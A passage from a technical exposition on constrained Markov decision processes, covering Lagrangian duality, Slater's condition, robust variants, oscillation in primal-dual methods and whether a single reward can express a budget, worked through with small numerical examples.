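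The hardness comes from applying the limit after every history instead of only at the start. Reward and cost are equal at every step in this construction, so with only a budget at the start, the best reward would be the lower of the budget and the highest reward of any policy. In an ordinary CMDP, averaging a policy's actions over the histories that lead to a state leaves its expected reward and cost unchanged. With a limit after each history, the averaged policy may exceed the limit after one history and incur too little cost after another.

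With memory, the agent can take the costly action only when it arrives from a term with "not". Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds policies with memory by computing, for each state, an approximate set of the reward-cost pairs that feasible policies can reach from there. The agent keeps one pair as its target, which is all it needs to remember of the history, and divides it among the next states, much as McMahan's algorithm divides a demand. Since the agent can randomize, each set is convex, and linear programs can compute it on a grid. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of different costs.

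## Why the Lagrangian bound is exact: zero duality gap

In an ordinary CMDP, which allows randomization and applies its budgets only from the start, prices can replace the budgets without changing the best reward. To see this, fix a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each budget and define the Lagrangian of a policy π as

L(π, λ) = R(π) + Σ λᵢ (bᵢ − Cᵢ(π)).

The policy earns its reward, gains λᵢ for each unit of budget i that it leaves unused, and pays λᵢ for each unit by which it exceeds that budget. For fixed multipliers, this is the value of π in an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ, plus the constant Σ λᵢbᵢ. Any method for ordinary processes can therefore find the highest value of the Lagrangian,

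d(λ) = max L(π, λ) over all policies π,

which is called the dual function.

Every value of d is an upper bound on the constrained optimum. If π is feasible, each term λᵢ(bᵢ − Cᵢ(π)) is at least zero, so R(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ d(λ). The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. The duality gap is that lowest bound minus the best reward of a feasible policy, so it is never negative.

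Reversing the order of the two optimizations in the dual problem gives the original constrained problem. For a fixed feasible policy, the minimum of the Lagrangian over the multipliers is R(π), attained at λ = 0. If the policy exceeds some budget, there is no minimum, because raising that budget's multiplier lowers the Lagrangian without limit. The best feasible reward is therefore the maximum over policies of the minimum over multipliers. The dual problem takes the minimum over multipliers of the maximum over policies, and a zero duality gap means that the two values are equal.

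The dual function is convex because L(π, λ) is linear in λ for each policy π, and the maximum of any collection of linear functions is convex. Rawat points out that this holds whether or not the original problem is convex. The dual problem also has only one unknown per budget, however many states the process has.

### The dual function of the machine

An ordinary process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so for the machine only two lines matter:

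always slow: 1 + 0.18λ,

always fast: 1.379 − 0.130λ.

The slope of each line is the policy's unused budget. The always-slow policy leaves 0.18 of the budget unused, and the always-fast policy exceeds it by 0.310 − 0.18 = 0.130. At each point, the dual function equals the higher of the two lines.

| Multiplier λ | Always slow | Always fast | Dual function d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.379 | 1.379 |
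| 0.5 | 1.090 | 1.314 | 1.314 |
| 1 | 1.180 | 1.249 | 1.249 |
| 11/9 ≈ 1.222 | 1.220 | 1.220 | 1.220 |
| 2 | 1.360 | 1.119 | 1.360 |

The plot of d is a shallow V. It starts at 1.379, falls along the always-fast line until λ = 11/9, and then rises along the always-slow line. The lowest bound is 1.22, which is exactly what the best randomized policy achieves.

That policy also shows why the bound cannot go any lower. The mixture puts weight 0.58 on always fast and 0.42 on always slow, so its Lagrangian is the same weighted average of the two lines. The slopes cancel, since 0.58 · 0.130 = 0.42 · 0.18, leaving a horizontal line at 1.22. The dual function is never below this line and touches it at 11/9.

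### A proof from linear programming

For a finite model, zero gap follows from the dual linear program. With λ fixed, the minimum of the program's objective is d(λ), which equals Σ λᵢbᵢ plus the optimal value of the process with reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ.

Minimizing over λ as well therefore solves both the dual linear program and the dual problem, so they have the same optimal value. If some policy is feasible, the original linear program has an optimal solution, because its feasible set is closed and bounded. By strong duality, the dual linear program then has an optimal solution with the same value, so the duality gap is zero and some multiplier λ attains the bound.

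If no policy is feasible, the dual function d is unbounded below. With a budget of −0.1 for the machine, the always-slow line becomes 1 − 0.1λ and the always-fast line falls even faster, so d decreases without bound as λ grows. An algorithm that minimizes d would push the multiplier toward infinity.

### A proof from the shape of the optimal value

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that also covers continuous states and actions. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy meets every budget with slack. The main step shows that the best reward V(b) is concave in the budgets b.

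Take two lists of budgets, b¹ and b², with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and any weight w between 0 and 1. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has the occupancy measure w · x₁ + (1 − w) · x₂. Its reward and costs are the same weighted averages of those of π₁ and π₂. It therefore meets the averaged budgets and earns w · V(b¹) + (1 − w) · V(b²). The best policy for the averaged budgets earns at least as much, hence

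V(w · b¹ + (1 − w) · b²) ≥ w · V(b¹) + (1 − w) · V(b²).

If one of the two lists has no feasible policy, its V counts as minus infinity and the inequality holds trivially.

For the remaining step, from concavity to zero gap, Paternain and colleagues cite a general theorem, but a direct argument is short. If a policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget, then all budgets close to b are feasible too. At such an interior point, a concave function has a supporting plane, which touches it at b and lies nowhere below it. So there are slopes λᵢ with

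V(b′) ≤ V(b) + Σ λᵢ (b′ᵢ − bᵢ) for all budgets b′.

The slopes are not negative, because more budget never lowers the best reward. Now take any policy π at all, feasible or not. It is feasible for budgets equal to its own costs, so

R(π) ≤ V(C(π)) ≤ V(b) + Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

Moving the sum to the left gives L(π, λ) ≤ V(b). This holds for every policy, so d(λ) ≤ V(b). Since d(λ) is also an upper bound on V(b), the two are equal.

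Convexity of the set of occupancy measures is enough for the argument. Cost does not have to be convex in the action probabilities, and it generally is not, as the skipped-inspection example showed.

### What was new in 2019

The ingredients predate the 2019 paper. Beutler and Ross, in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had already used a Lagrange multiplier to reduce a problem with one limit on average cost to an unconstrained one. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) includes the Lagrangian approach in its theory. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, call the proof of zero duality gap for discounted problems standard, citing both a theorem in Altman's book and the 2019 paper.

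Paternain and colleagues take the convexity of the set of occupancy measures from Borkar. Borkar's 1988 proof averages the probability distributions over whole runs that two policies produce, then constructs, step by step, a third policy that produces the average. Borkar worked with countably many states, whereas the 2019 paper applies the result to states and actions in closed, bounded regions of Euclidean space. Convexity still holds there because choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start averages their occupancy measures. Borkar also proved that the set is compact, but the concavity argument does not need this.

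The 2019 paper's main contribution was thus to state the result for the problem reinforcement learning researchers were trying to solve, a search over policies in which neither the objective nor the constraints are convex. Researchers had been adjusting multipliers during training without knowing how far the resulting bound might be from the true optimum. The paper also bounds the duality gap for policies with limited flexibility, such as neural networks, and the number of multiplier updates needed to get near the optimum if a learning algorithm nearly maximizes the Lagrangian at each update.

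Paternain and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that must cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses a bridge marked unsafe, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved each penalized problem exactly, with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the measured gap effectively vanished. When they used a single step of policy improvement instead, the gap shrank more slowly. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

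### Slater's condition bounds the multiplier

In a finite model Slater's condition is not needed for a zero gap, but it still limits how large an optimal multiplier can be. Suppose there is one budget and a policy π̄ leaves at least ξ > 0 of it unused. If λ\* is an optimal multiplier, then

V(b) = d(λ\*) ≥ L(π̄, λ\*) ≥ R(π̄) + λ\* ξ,

and therefore

λ\* ≤ (V(b) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

Ding and colleagues prove this bound in the same way. For the machine, the always-slow policy earns 1.00 and leaves 0.18 unused, so λ\* ≤ (1.22 − 1.00)/0.18 = 11/9, which is the exact multiplier. The bound is tight whenever the slack policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ\*, as the always-slow policy does.

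With the third speed, "Medium", the bound on the multiplier can be loose. The best reward is then 1.290, and the always-slow policy gives a bound of 0.290/0.18 ≈ 1.61, while the true multiplier is 0.69. The always-medium policy leaves only 0.027 of the budget unused, but its bound is exact because it maximizes the Lagrangian at λ\*. So the policy that leaves the most budget unused does not necessarily give the best bound.

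If there are several budgets and some policy leaves ξ unused in each, the same steps bound the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses the simple bound 1/ξ, which applies when normalized rewards lie between 0 and 1. Bounding the sum also bounds each multiplier, even when the dual does not determine them individually, as with the two regulators who impose the same limit.

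If no policy has any slack, the duality gap is still zero, but the bound on the optimal multipliers no longer holds. They can be arbitrarily large, as for the machine with a budget of 0, and nothing makes an algorithm settle on a particular one.

Algorithms use the bound to keep multipliers within a fixed range. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study problems where an outer algorithm keeps adjusting the rewards and costs of a CMDP that an inner algorithm solves. They assume that the slack never falls below a fixed amount, whatever the outer algorithm chooses, so one range is always valid. Their formula would let the machine's multiplier reach about 44, far above the true value of 1.22, because it uses only the largest possible reward and the slack.

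A range of at least twice the true multiplier has a further use. Suppose an algorithm returns a policy that exceeds the budget by u ≥ 0, and that for some penalty rate κ ≥ 2λ\*,

V(b) − R(π) + κu ≤ δ.

The supporting plane gives R(π) ≤ V(b) + λ\* u, which limits how much extra reward the policy can gain from an overrun u. Therefore (κ − λ\*)u ≤ δ and u ≤ 2δ/κ, so a high reward cannot offset a large overrun. Ding and colleagues use a similar result to turn a joint guarantee on reward and overrun into one on the overrun alone.

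### When infinite models need the condition

In a finite model, V is piecewise linear and has a finite slope even at the smallest feasible budget. In an infinite model, the slope there can be infinite. For example, suppose each action is a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a². Mixing different actions gives the same reward as always taking their average, but at a higher cost, so V(b) = √b for budgets b up to 1. The optimal multiplier is the slope 1/(2√b), which grows without limit as b approaches 0.

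With a budget of 0, the only feasible setting is a = 0, so the best reward is 0. For a multiplier λ ≥ 1/2, the Lagrangian is largest at a = 1/(2λ), which gives the bound d(λ) = 1/(4λ). This bound approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the duality gap is zero even though no multiplier is optimal.

A duality gap can appear when the actions approach a combination of reward and cost that none of them attains. Suppose action 0 has no reward or cost, and each action k = 1, 2, 3, … has reward 1 and cost 1/k. With a budget of 0, only action 0 is feasible, so the best reward is 0. But the Lagrangian bound is 1 for every multiplier λ, because the penalty λ/k becomes negligible as k grows. With any positive budget, some action k is feasible, so the best reward is 1. Slater's condition then holds and the gap is zero.

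The dial has no such gap because its settings form a closed, bounded set and reward and cost vary continuously with the setting. More generally, if the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact and expected reward and costs are continuous on it, the maximum and minimum can be swapped by Sion's minimax theorem. The gap is then zero even without Slater's condition, although an optimal multiplier may not exist.

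*Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) studies processes that can change state at any moment up to a fixed end time. It uses a policy that stays strictly under every budget to obtain finite multipliers, and concludes that the two linear programs both have optimal solutions and that their values are equal.

*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proves there is no gap between the two linear programs for countably many states and total expected costs, which include discounted costs as a special case. The theorems cover transient processes and processes that satisfy a uniform stability condition. Altman also computes the optimal value from finite-state approximations without a Slater-type condition, which most earlier approximation methods and Saldi's later grid method require.

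Even a zero gap and an optimal multiplier do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Rawat gives the example of minimizing e⁻ˣ over x ≥ 0. Slater's condition holds and the primal and dual problems both have the value 0, but no x attains it. The agent that could choose ever better states k = 1, 2, 3, … also had no optimal policy.

### Deterministic policies leave a gap

If the operator may use only deterministic policies, the best feasible reward for the machine falls from 1.22 to 1.00. The dual function does not change, because for each multiplier some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian. The lowest bound is still 1.22, so the duality gap is 0.22.

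The same holds for every finite CMDP. The dual problem for deterministic policies has the same value as the dual problem for all policies, which is the best randomized reward. The duality gap for deterministic policies is therefore the reward the operator loses by not randomizing. For the repair crew choosing between three sites, it is 6.5 − 6 = 0.5.

The concavity argument fails when the two-speed machine is restricted to deterministic policies. The best reward is then 1.00 for budgets from 0 up to 0.310 and 1.379 from there on, a step function that is not concave. The dual gives the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it, which rises in a straight line from 1.00 at budget 0 to 1.379 at budget 0.310 and then stays flat. The duality gap at any budget is the difference between the two functions, so it is zero at budget 0 and at budgets of 0.310 or more.

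### Uncertain costs and uncertain transitions

A robust CMDP allows for errors in the model by using a set of possible models instead of one. The policy must meet every budget under every model in the set and maximize its worst-case reward over the set. Whether the duality gap remains zero depends on which part of the model is uncertain.

V remains concave when the rewards and costs are uncertain but the transitions are fixed. Each policy then has a single occupancy measure. Its worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions of that measure, so it is convex, and its worst-case reward is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore gives a worst-case reward at least as high as the average of their worst-case rewards, and a worst-case cost no higher than the average of their worst-case costs. If there are finitely many possible cost functions,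 the problem is an ordinary CMDP with a separate budget constraint for each. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also uses state-action frequencies to solve problems with uncertain rewards, but uses value functions and stronger assumptions when the transitions are uncertain.

When the transitions are uncertain, the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each model, but this doesn't necessarily create a duality gap. Suppose the operator knows only that running the machine fast causes a breakdown with probability between 0.3 and 0.5. For every stationary policy, 0.5 is the worst case for both reward and cost, so the operator can solve the original problem and be guaranteed 1.22.

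The situation changes when reward and cost have different worst cases. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct a process with two states, here called Home and Away. The process starts in Home. The action "Stay" keeps it there, and "Go" moves it to Away with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From Away it always returns to Home. Each step in Home earns a reward of 1, but the process must spend at least a certain share of its time in Away, which limits its time in Home. The discount factor is 0.5.

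Let q be the probability of choosing "Go" in Home. If "Go" succeeds with probability ℓ, the flow equations give a share of 1/(1 + 0.5qℓ) for Home. The reward is lowest when ℓ = 0.75 and the cost is highest when ℓ = 0.25, so

worst-case reward = 1/(1 + 0.375q), worst-case cost = 1/(1 + 0.125q).

The numerical example that Ma and colleagues give of the gap is invalid. Its numbers correspond to a budget of 0.5, but every policy has a worst-case cost of at least 8/9, so none is feasible. Ma and colleagues also subtract the dual value from the constrained optimum, which can never give a positive result, yet they report 21/22. Their formulas do give a valid example for a budget of 17/18 ≈ 0.944.

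For this budget, q must be at least 8/17 ≈ 0.471, and a larger q only lowers the reward. The best stationary policy therefore earns 1/(1 + 0.375 · 8/17) = 0.85.

Always staying has a reward and cost of 1, so its Lagrangian is the line 1 − λ/18. Always going has a reward of 8/11 and a cost of 8/9, so its line is 8/11 + λ/18. Ma and colleagues show that one of these two policies always maximizes the Lagrangian. The lines cross at λ = 27/11, where the dual bound is 19/22 ≈ 0.864. The gap is 19/22 − 0.85 = 3/220, or about 0.014.

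Tossing a fair coin once, at the start, closes this gap. The policy always stays in half the runs and always goes in the other half, so the worst-case cost is (1 + 8/9)/2 = 17/18 and the worst-case reward is (1 + 8/11)/2 = 19/22. In an ordinary CMDP, some stationary policy would match both numbers. Here the matching probability depends on the model. A stationary policy has to choose "Go" with probability 0.421 to match the reward at ℓ = 0.75, but with probability 0.471 to match the cost at ℓ = 0.25, so no single q matches both.

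Choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start of each run closes the gap in general under Slater's condition. The mixture's worst-case reward is at least the average of the two policies' worst-case rewards, and its worst-case cost is at most the average of their worst-case costs, so V is concave again. According to Ma and colleagues, Zhang and coauthors proved zero gap for such mixtures in 2024 but changed the problem by doing so, because the classical definition uses stationary policies. Mixtures and stationary policies achieve the same best reward in an ordinary CMDP, but not when transitions are uncertain.

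Closing the gap would not by itself make the robust problem easy. For fixed multipliers, the robust Lagrangian combines the worst-case reward under one model with the worst-case cost under another, so it is no longer the value of a single decision process. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that, with several budgets, even deciding whether a feasible stationary policy exists is NP-hard. This holds even when each state-action pair has a finite list of possible transitions and the worst case can be selected separately for each pair. Without budgets, dynamic programming can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time under the same kind of uncertainty.

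Their result also contradicts earlier claims, including one by Kitamura and other coauthors, that small improving steps efficiently lead to a nearly optimal policy. In a counterexample with three states and two transition models, one policy has a worst-case total cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it under the other.

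Ma and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. It improves the reward while the budgets hold and otherwise reduces the cost that exceeds its budget. Their guarantee leaves an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, a term they omitted from an earlier version of the paper. They also caution that a positive duality gap does not prove that methods with multipliers must fail.

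## Why the right multiplier does not by itself give the right policy

Even when the duality gap is zero, a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier may not be optimal. At the machine's optimal multiplier of 11/9, every policy has a Lagrangian of 1.22, so an algorithm for ordinary Markov decision processes may return always slow, which leaves the whole budget unused, or always fast, which exceeds it. Changing the multiplier does not help, because at any other value one of these two policies is the only maximizer.

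Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every optimal policy of a CMDP maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ\*. If π is optimal, then

V(b) = R(π) ≤ L(π, λ\*) ≤ d(λ\*) = V(b),

so π attains the maximum. The converse fails. A maximizer is optimal only if it also stays within every budget and uses up each budget that has a positive multiplier, and an algorithm for ordinary processes checks neither condition.

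When all optimal stationary policies randomize, the right multiplier is not enough to identify one, because some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian too. If the Lagrangian has a unique maximizer, that policy is optimal.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 post by Csaba Szepesvári, compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice wins equally often with any strategy, but Bob could exploit any strategy of hers except the uniform one. In the machine example, the policy corresponds to Alice's strategy and the multiplier to Bob's. If the policy is always slow, lowering the multiplier to 0 reduces the Lagrangian from 1.22 to 1.00, and if it is always fast, raising the multiplier reduces the Lagrangian without limit. The Lagrangian stays at 1.22 for every multiplier only if the policy has a cost of exactly 0.18.

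### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same failure with two constraints. An agent earns 1 for each step in region R0, but it must also monitor regions R1 and R2, spending at least a third of its time in each in the long run. From R0 it has to move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. To express the requirement for R1 as a budget, each step outside R1 has a cost of 1, and the average cost per step can be at most 2/3. A second budget does the same for R2.

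The requirements leave at most a third of the time for R0, so no feasible policy earns more than 1/3. The agent can earn 1/3 by flipping a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available actions, so that it spends a third of its time in each region.

Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the multipliers. Apart from a constant that is the same for all policies, a step in R0 adds 1 to the Lagrangian, a step in R1 adds λ₁ and a step in R2 adds λ₂. The possible cases are:

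| Multipliers | Policies that maximize the Lagrangian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 every second step | R1 and R2 share half the time, so one of them gets at most 1/4 |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Spend no time in the region with the lower multiplier | That region misses its requirement |
| One above 1, the other lower | Stay in the region with the higher multiplier | The other region misses its requirement |
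| Equal and above 1 | Spend all the time in R1 and R2 | The reward is 0 |
| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | The optimum ties with all other policies |

The optimal multipliers are both 1. With these multipliers, the Lagrangian is 1/3 for every policy, and this equals the optimal reward because the duality gap is zero. The multipliers therefore determine the optimal reward but don't identify a policy that achieves it.

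### Dual descent keeps switching

Dual descent looks for the optimal multiplier step by step. In round k, it finds a policy πₖ that maximizes the Lagrangian at the current multiplier λₖ, and then sets

λₖ₊₁ = max { 0, λₖ + η (C(πₖ) − b) },

where η > 0 is a step size. The multiplier rises after a round that exceeds the budget and falls after one that leaves some of it unused.

In the machine example, with step size η = 1 and a starting multiplier of λ = 0, always fast maximizes the Lagrangian for the first ten rounds. Each round raises the multiplier by 0.130, and it reaches 1.303. Always slow is then better and lowers it to 1.123, a drop of 0.18. Always fast is then better again and raises it to 1.254. From then on the multiplier stays between 1.04 and 1.36. A smaller step size narrows this band, but the policy still switches between always fast and always slow, because the best response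 changes from one to the other when the multiplier crosses 11/9.

The average over rounds does approach the optimum. As long as the multiplier never hits zero, it equals η times the total overrun so far, so the average overrun after K rounds is λ_K / (ηK). This tends to zero because λ_K stays bounded. After 100 rounds, the operator has used the always-fast policy in 62, for an average cost of 0.192. After 1,000 rounds, the count is 584 and the average cost is 0.181. The share of fast rounds tends to 0.58, the weight in the optimal mixture policy.

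A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers, usually with one gradient step each. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran one on the monitoring problem for 400,000 rounds of ten steps each, and the policy was still switching near the end. After one multiplier passed 1, the policy took about 8,000 more rounds to change. The multiplier kept growing during those rounds, so the temporary violations were larger than with exact maximization. Stopping such a method at an arbitrary round therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

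### Which variable should change slowly

Szepesvári traces the oscillation to the order of the two optimizations. Solving the CMDP means finding the policy whose lowest Lagrangian over all multipliers is as high as possible. An algorithm for this problem should change the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, so that the multiplier stays close to its best response to the current policy. If the speeds are reversed, the algorithm solves the dual problem instead. The multiplier then converges, but the policy tracks its best response to the multiplier, and that best response jumps.

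The argument relies on Danskin's theorem. Let Φ(x) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian over multipliers for occupancy measure x. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of Φ equals the gradient of the Lagrangian in x with the multiplier held at its best response, so a policy update can treat the multiplier as fixed even though it will change in response. Szepesvári concedes that these conditions fail for a CMDP, because the best response is 0 when the policy is strictly within its budget and infinite when the policy exceeds it.

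An upper limit Λ on the multiplier removes the infinity. With one budget, the lowest Lagrangian is then

Φ(x) = R(x) − Λ · max { 0, C(x) − b }.

For the machine, with any Λ above 11/9, Φ rises with the share of time spent running fast until that share reaches 40%, then falls. The peak is the constrained optimum, and a slowly changing policy oscillates around it, with smaller swings for smaller step sizes.

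Szepesvári's simulation has one state and two actions. The second action gives 1 more reward than the first but has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.5. The step sizes are 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one. If the policy is the slow variable, its probability of choosing the second action converges to the optimal value of 0.5, but if the multiplier is the slow variable, the policy keeps swinging between always choosing the first action and always choosing the second.

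Most published two-timescale algorithms for CMDPs nevertheless updated the multiplier on the slower timescale. This lets any existing algorithm for ordinary MDPs handle the fast updates. Szepesvári cites Borkar's 2005 algorithm, its extension by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, and later work by Tessler and coauthors as examples, and objects in particular to Borkar's suggestion that the policy also converges. He had seen no complete analysis of his own proposal, listed a proof as an open problem, and called the oscillations and slow convergence in his simulation worrying. He expects only a local optimum if the algorithm adjusts the parameters of a policy instead of an occupancy measure.

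### Averaging the policies

The simplest remedy is to use the average over all rounds instead of the last policy. In a small model, one can average the occupancy measures and convert the result to a stationary policy. For the machine, the resulting probability converges to the correct value, 0.488.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write the average as the sum of the policies divided by their number. This formula is correct if it means drawing one policy at random and following it throughout, but not if it means averaging the action probabilities, which would put the machine over its budget.

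With neural networks, neither the occupancy measures nor a compact description of the average is usually available, so the algorithm has to store every policy it produced and draw one for each run. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to the memory this takes and to the weak safety guarantee, since the budget holds only on average over the draw.

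### Keeping the multiplier during execution

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier after training. They train one policy that takes the state and the multiplier as inputs and maximizes the Lagrangian for every multiplier in some range. During execution, the agent follows this policy for a fixed-length epoch, measures its average cost, updates the multiplier by the rule above, and repeats.

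Their theorem concerns long-run averages and makes three assumptions. Slater's condition holds, the difference between cost and budget at any step is at most B in absolute value, and the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost. The agent's average cost then stays within each budget in the limit with probability one, and its expected average reward is at least

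V(b) − ηB²/2.

For one budget, the proof of the reward bound is short. Let Ĉₖ be the measured cost in epoch k. Squaring the update rule gives

λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² + 2ηλₖ(Ĉₖ − b) + η²B².

Since πₖ maximizes the Lagrangian, R(πₖ) + λₖ(b − C(πₖ)) = d(λₖ) ≥ V(b), so the expected value of λₖ(Ĉₖ − b) is at most R(πₖ) − V(b). Substituting this, taking expectations and adding up K epochs from λ₀ = 0 gives

0 ≤ 2η Σ (E[R(πₖ)] − V(b)) + Kη²B².

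Dividing by 2ηK gives the bound. With n budgets, the squared changes of all the multipliers add up, so this argument gives an error of nηB²/2. The theorem's statement omits the factor n.

In the long-run version of the machine, the best reward is 1.18 and the optimal multiplier is 1. With step size η = 0.01 and B = 0.82, the theorem guarantees that the loss of reward is at most 0.0034. But the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by only about 0.0015 in each epoch of always running fast, so the operator runs fast for about 650 epochs before slowing down. A smaller step size lowers the bound on the loss but prolongs this initial overrun. The overrun has no effect on a long-run average, but discounting gives the early steps the most weight, and the theorem does not cover the discounted case.

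The multiplier tracks past overruns, so the method resembles the steering policies for long-run averages. Since the multiplier cannot fall below zero, the agent gets only limited credit for staying under budget.

In a larger test, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent to move around a square with four regions that it had to occupy at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to many agents that share a budget, such as buildings on a power grid. Each agent exchanges its multiplier with its neighbours, and the method worked with up to 1,000 agents. Without the exchange, the buildings stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely.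 The method assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, and it limits how far an average limit can be exceeded but does not rule out violations.

### Changing the Lagrangian so that the last policy converges

Other methods break the tie between policies so that the last policy is good enough to use by itself, a property called last-iterate convergence. One way to do this is to add a bonus for randomizing. The entropy of a policy in a state measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions, and it is zero if the policy always takes the same action. Adding τ times the entropy to the reward at every step, for some τ > 0, makes the maximizer of the Lagrangian unique, and the maximizer then changes smoothly with the multiplier.

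With τ = 0.1, the machine's best probability of running fast falls gradually from 0.63 at λ = 1 to 0.21 at λ = 1.5. At λ ≈ 1.166 it is 0.488, so the operator gets exactly the optimal policy. In general, the bonus biases the policy, and the bias shrinks with τ. But a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. With τ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes the probability by about 0.09.

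The augmented Lagrangian breaks the tie with a quadratic penalty. For one budget, let u = C(π) − b be the overrun, which is negative when some of the budget is unused. Unless the policy is far below its budget, the augmented Lagrangian is

R(π) − λu − (β/2)u²,

with β > 0. At λ = 11/9 and β = 1, this equals 1.22 − u²/2 for the machine, so only policies that use exactly the whole budget attain 1.22. A wrong multiplier now leads to a moderate error instead of a jump. Starting from λ = 0 with β = 10, and raising the multiplier by half of βu after each round, the policy's cost goes from 0.302 to 0.241, 0.211 and 0.195 on its way to 0.18.

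The penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost, so no fixed reward for each state and action can reproduce it. The Bellman equation therefore does not apply directly, although the problem is still concave in the occupancy measure. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from May 2026, proves that order 1/ε² multiplier updates are enough to find a policy whose reward is within ε of optimal and whose costs exceed no budget by more than ε. The method needs order 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total, including those for the policy updates between multiplier updates. The proof assumes that the process can start in every state, and the bound gets much worse if any state has a small starting probability. The machine always starts in Running, so the theorem does not cover it.

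Lu and colleagues removed this assumption in October 2026, requiring only Slater's condition. They combine the entropy bonus with a quadratic term that keeps the multipliers small. Solving for the policy almost exactly at each multiplier takes about 1/ε² gradient evaluations. One policy update per multiplier update is also enough, because a small change in the multiplier moves the target policy only slightly, so the previous policy is a good starting point.

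| Method | Every state a possible start? | Gradient evaluations | Growth when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | Required | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Entropy bonus, one policy update at a time | Not required | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, after solving the first round accurately | Not required | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Entropy bonus, policy almost exact in each round | Not required | 1/ε² | 4 times |

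The October rates omit logarithmic factors. With K policy updates per round and an accurate start, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, so three updates reduce it to 2.375. These theorems assume that each policy is evaluated exactly, though Lu and colleagues also analyse evaluation errors.

Both papers have versions for log-linear policies, whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of given features. The error from using these features must be as small as order ε¹⁶ in the May paper and ε⁴ in the October one. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also adds a regularizing term to the Lagrangian to get a last-iterate guarantee. According to *CSPO* (2026), augmented Lagrangians can still oscillate in deep reinforcement learning because the same parameter β controls both the penalty and the multiplier's growth, and β often needs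 tuning for each task.

### Can one reward express a budget?

The failure of fixed weights bears on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward function can express any goal. For any reward function on the machine's three state-action pairs, even one unrelated to r and c, the expected total reward is linear along the segment from always slow to always fast. It is therefore either constant or highest at one end, so no such reward function makes the operator's best policy better than all others.

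Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. They prove that a single reward on the same states and actions, with the same discount factor, can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. A budget does not generally meet this condition, except in trivial cases such as when every policy is within the budget. In their version, policies within the budget are ranked by reward, and those that exceed it rank below them, with larger overruns ranking lower. For the machine, a policy's rank rises from always slow to the optimum and then drops, which is impossible for a linear function.

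*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) criticizes a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. This is true, but a CMDP generally isn't a weighted combination of objectives.

The reward hypothesis is easier to defend if a goal is just a particular deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for following that policy and −1 for anything else makes the policy optimal. But whoever writes this reward must already know the policy, so this method does not help find one that respects a budget.

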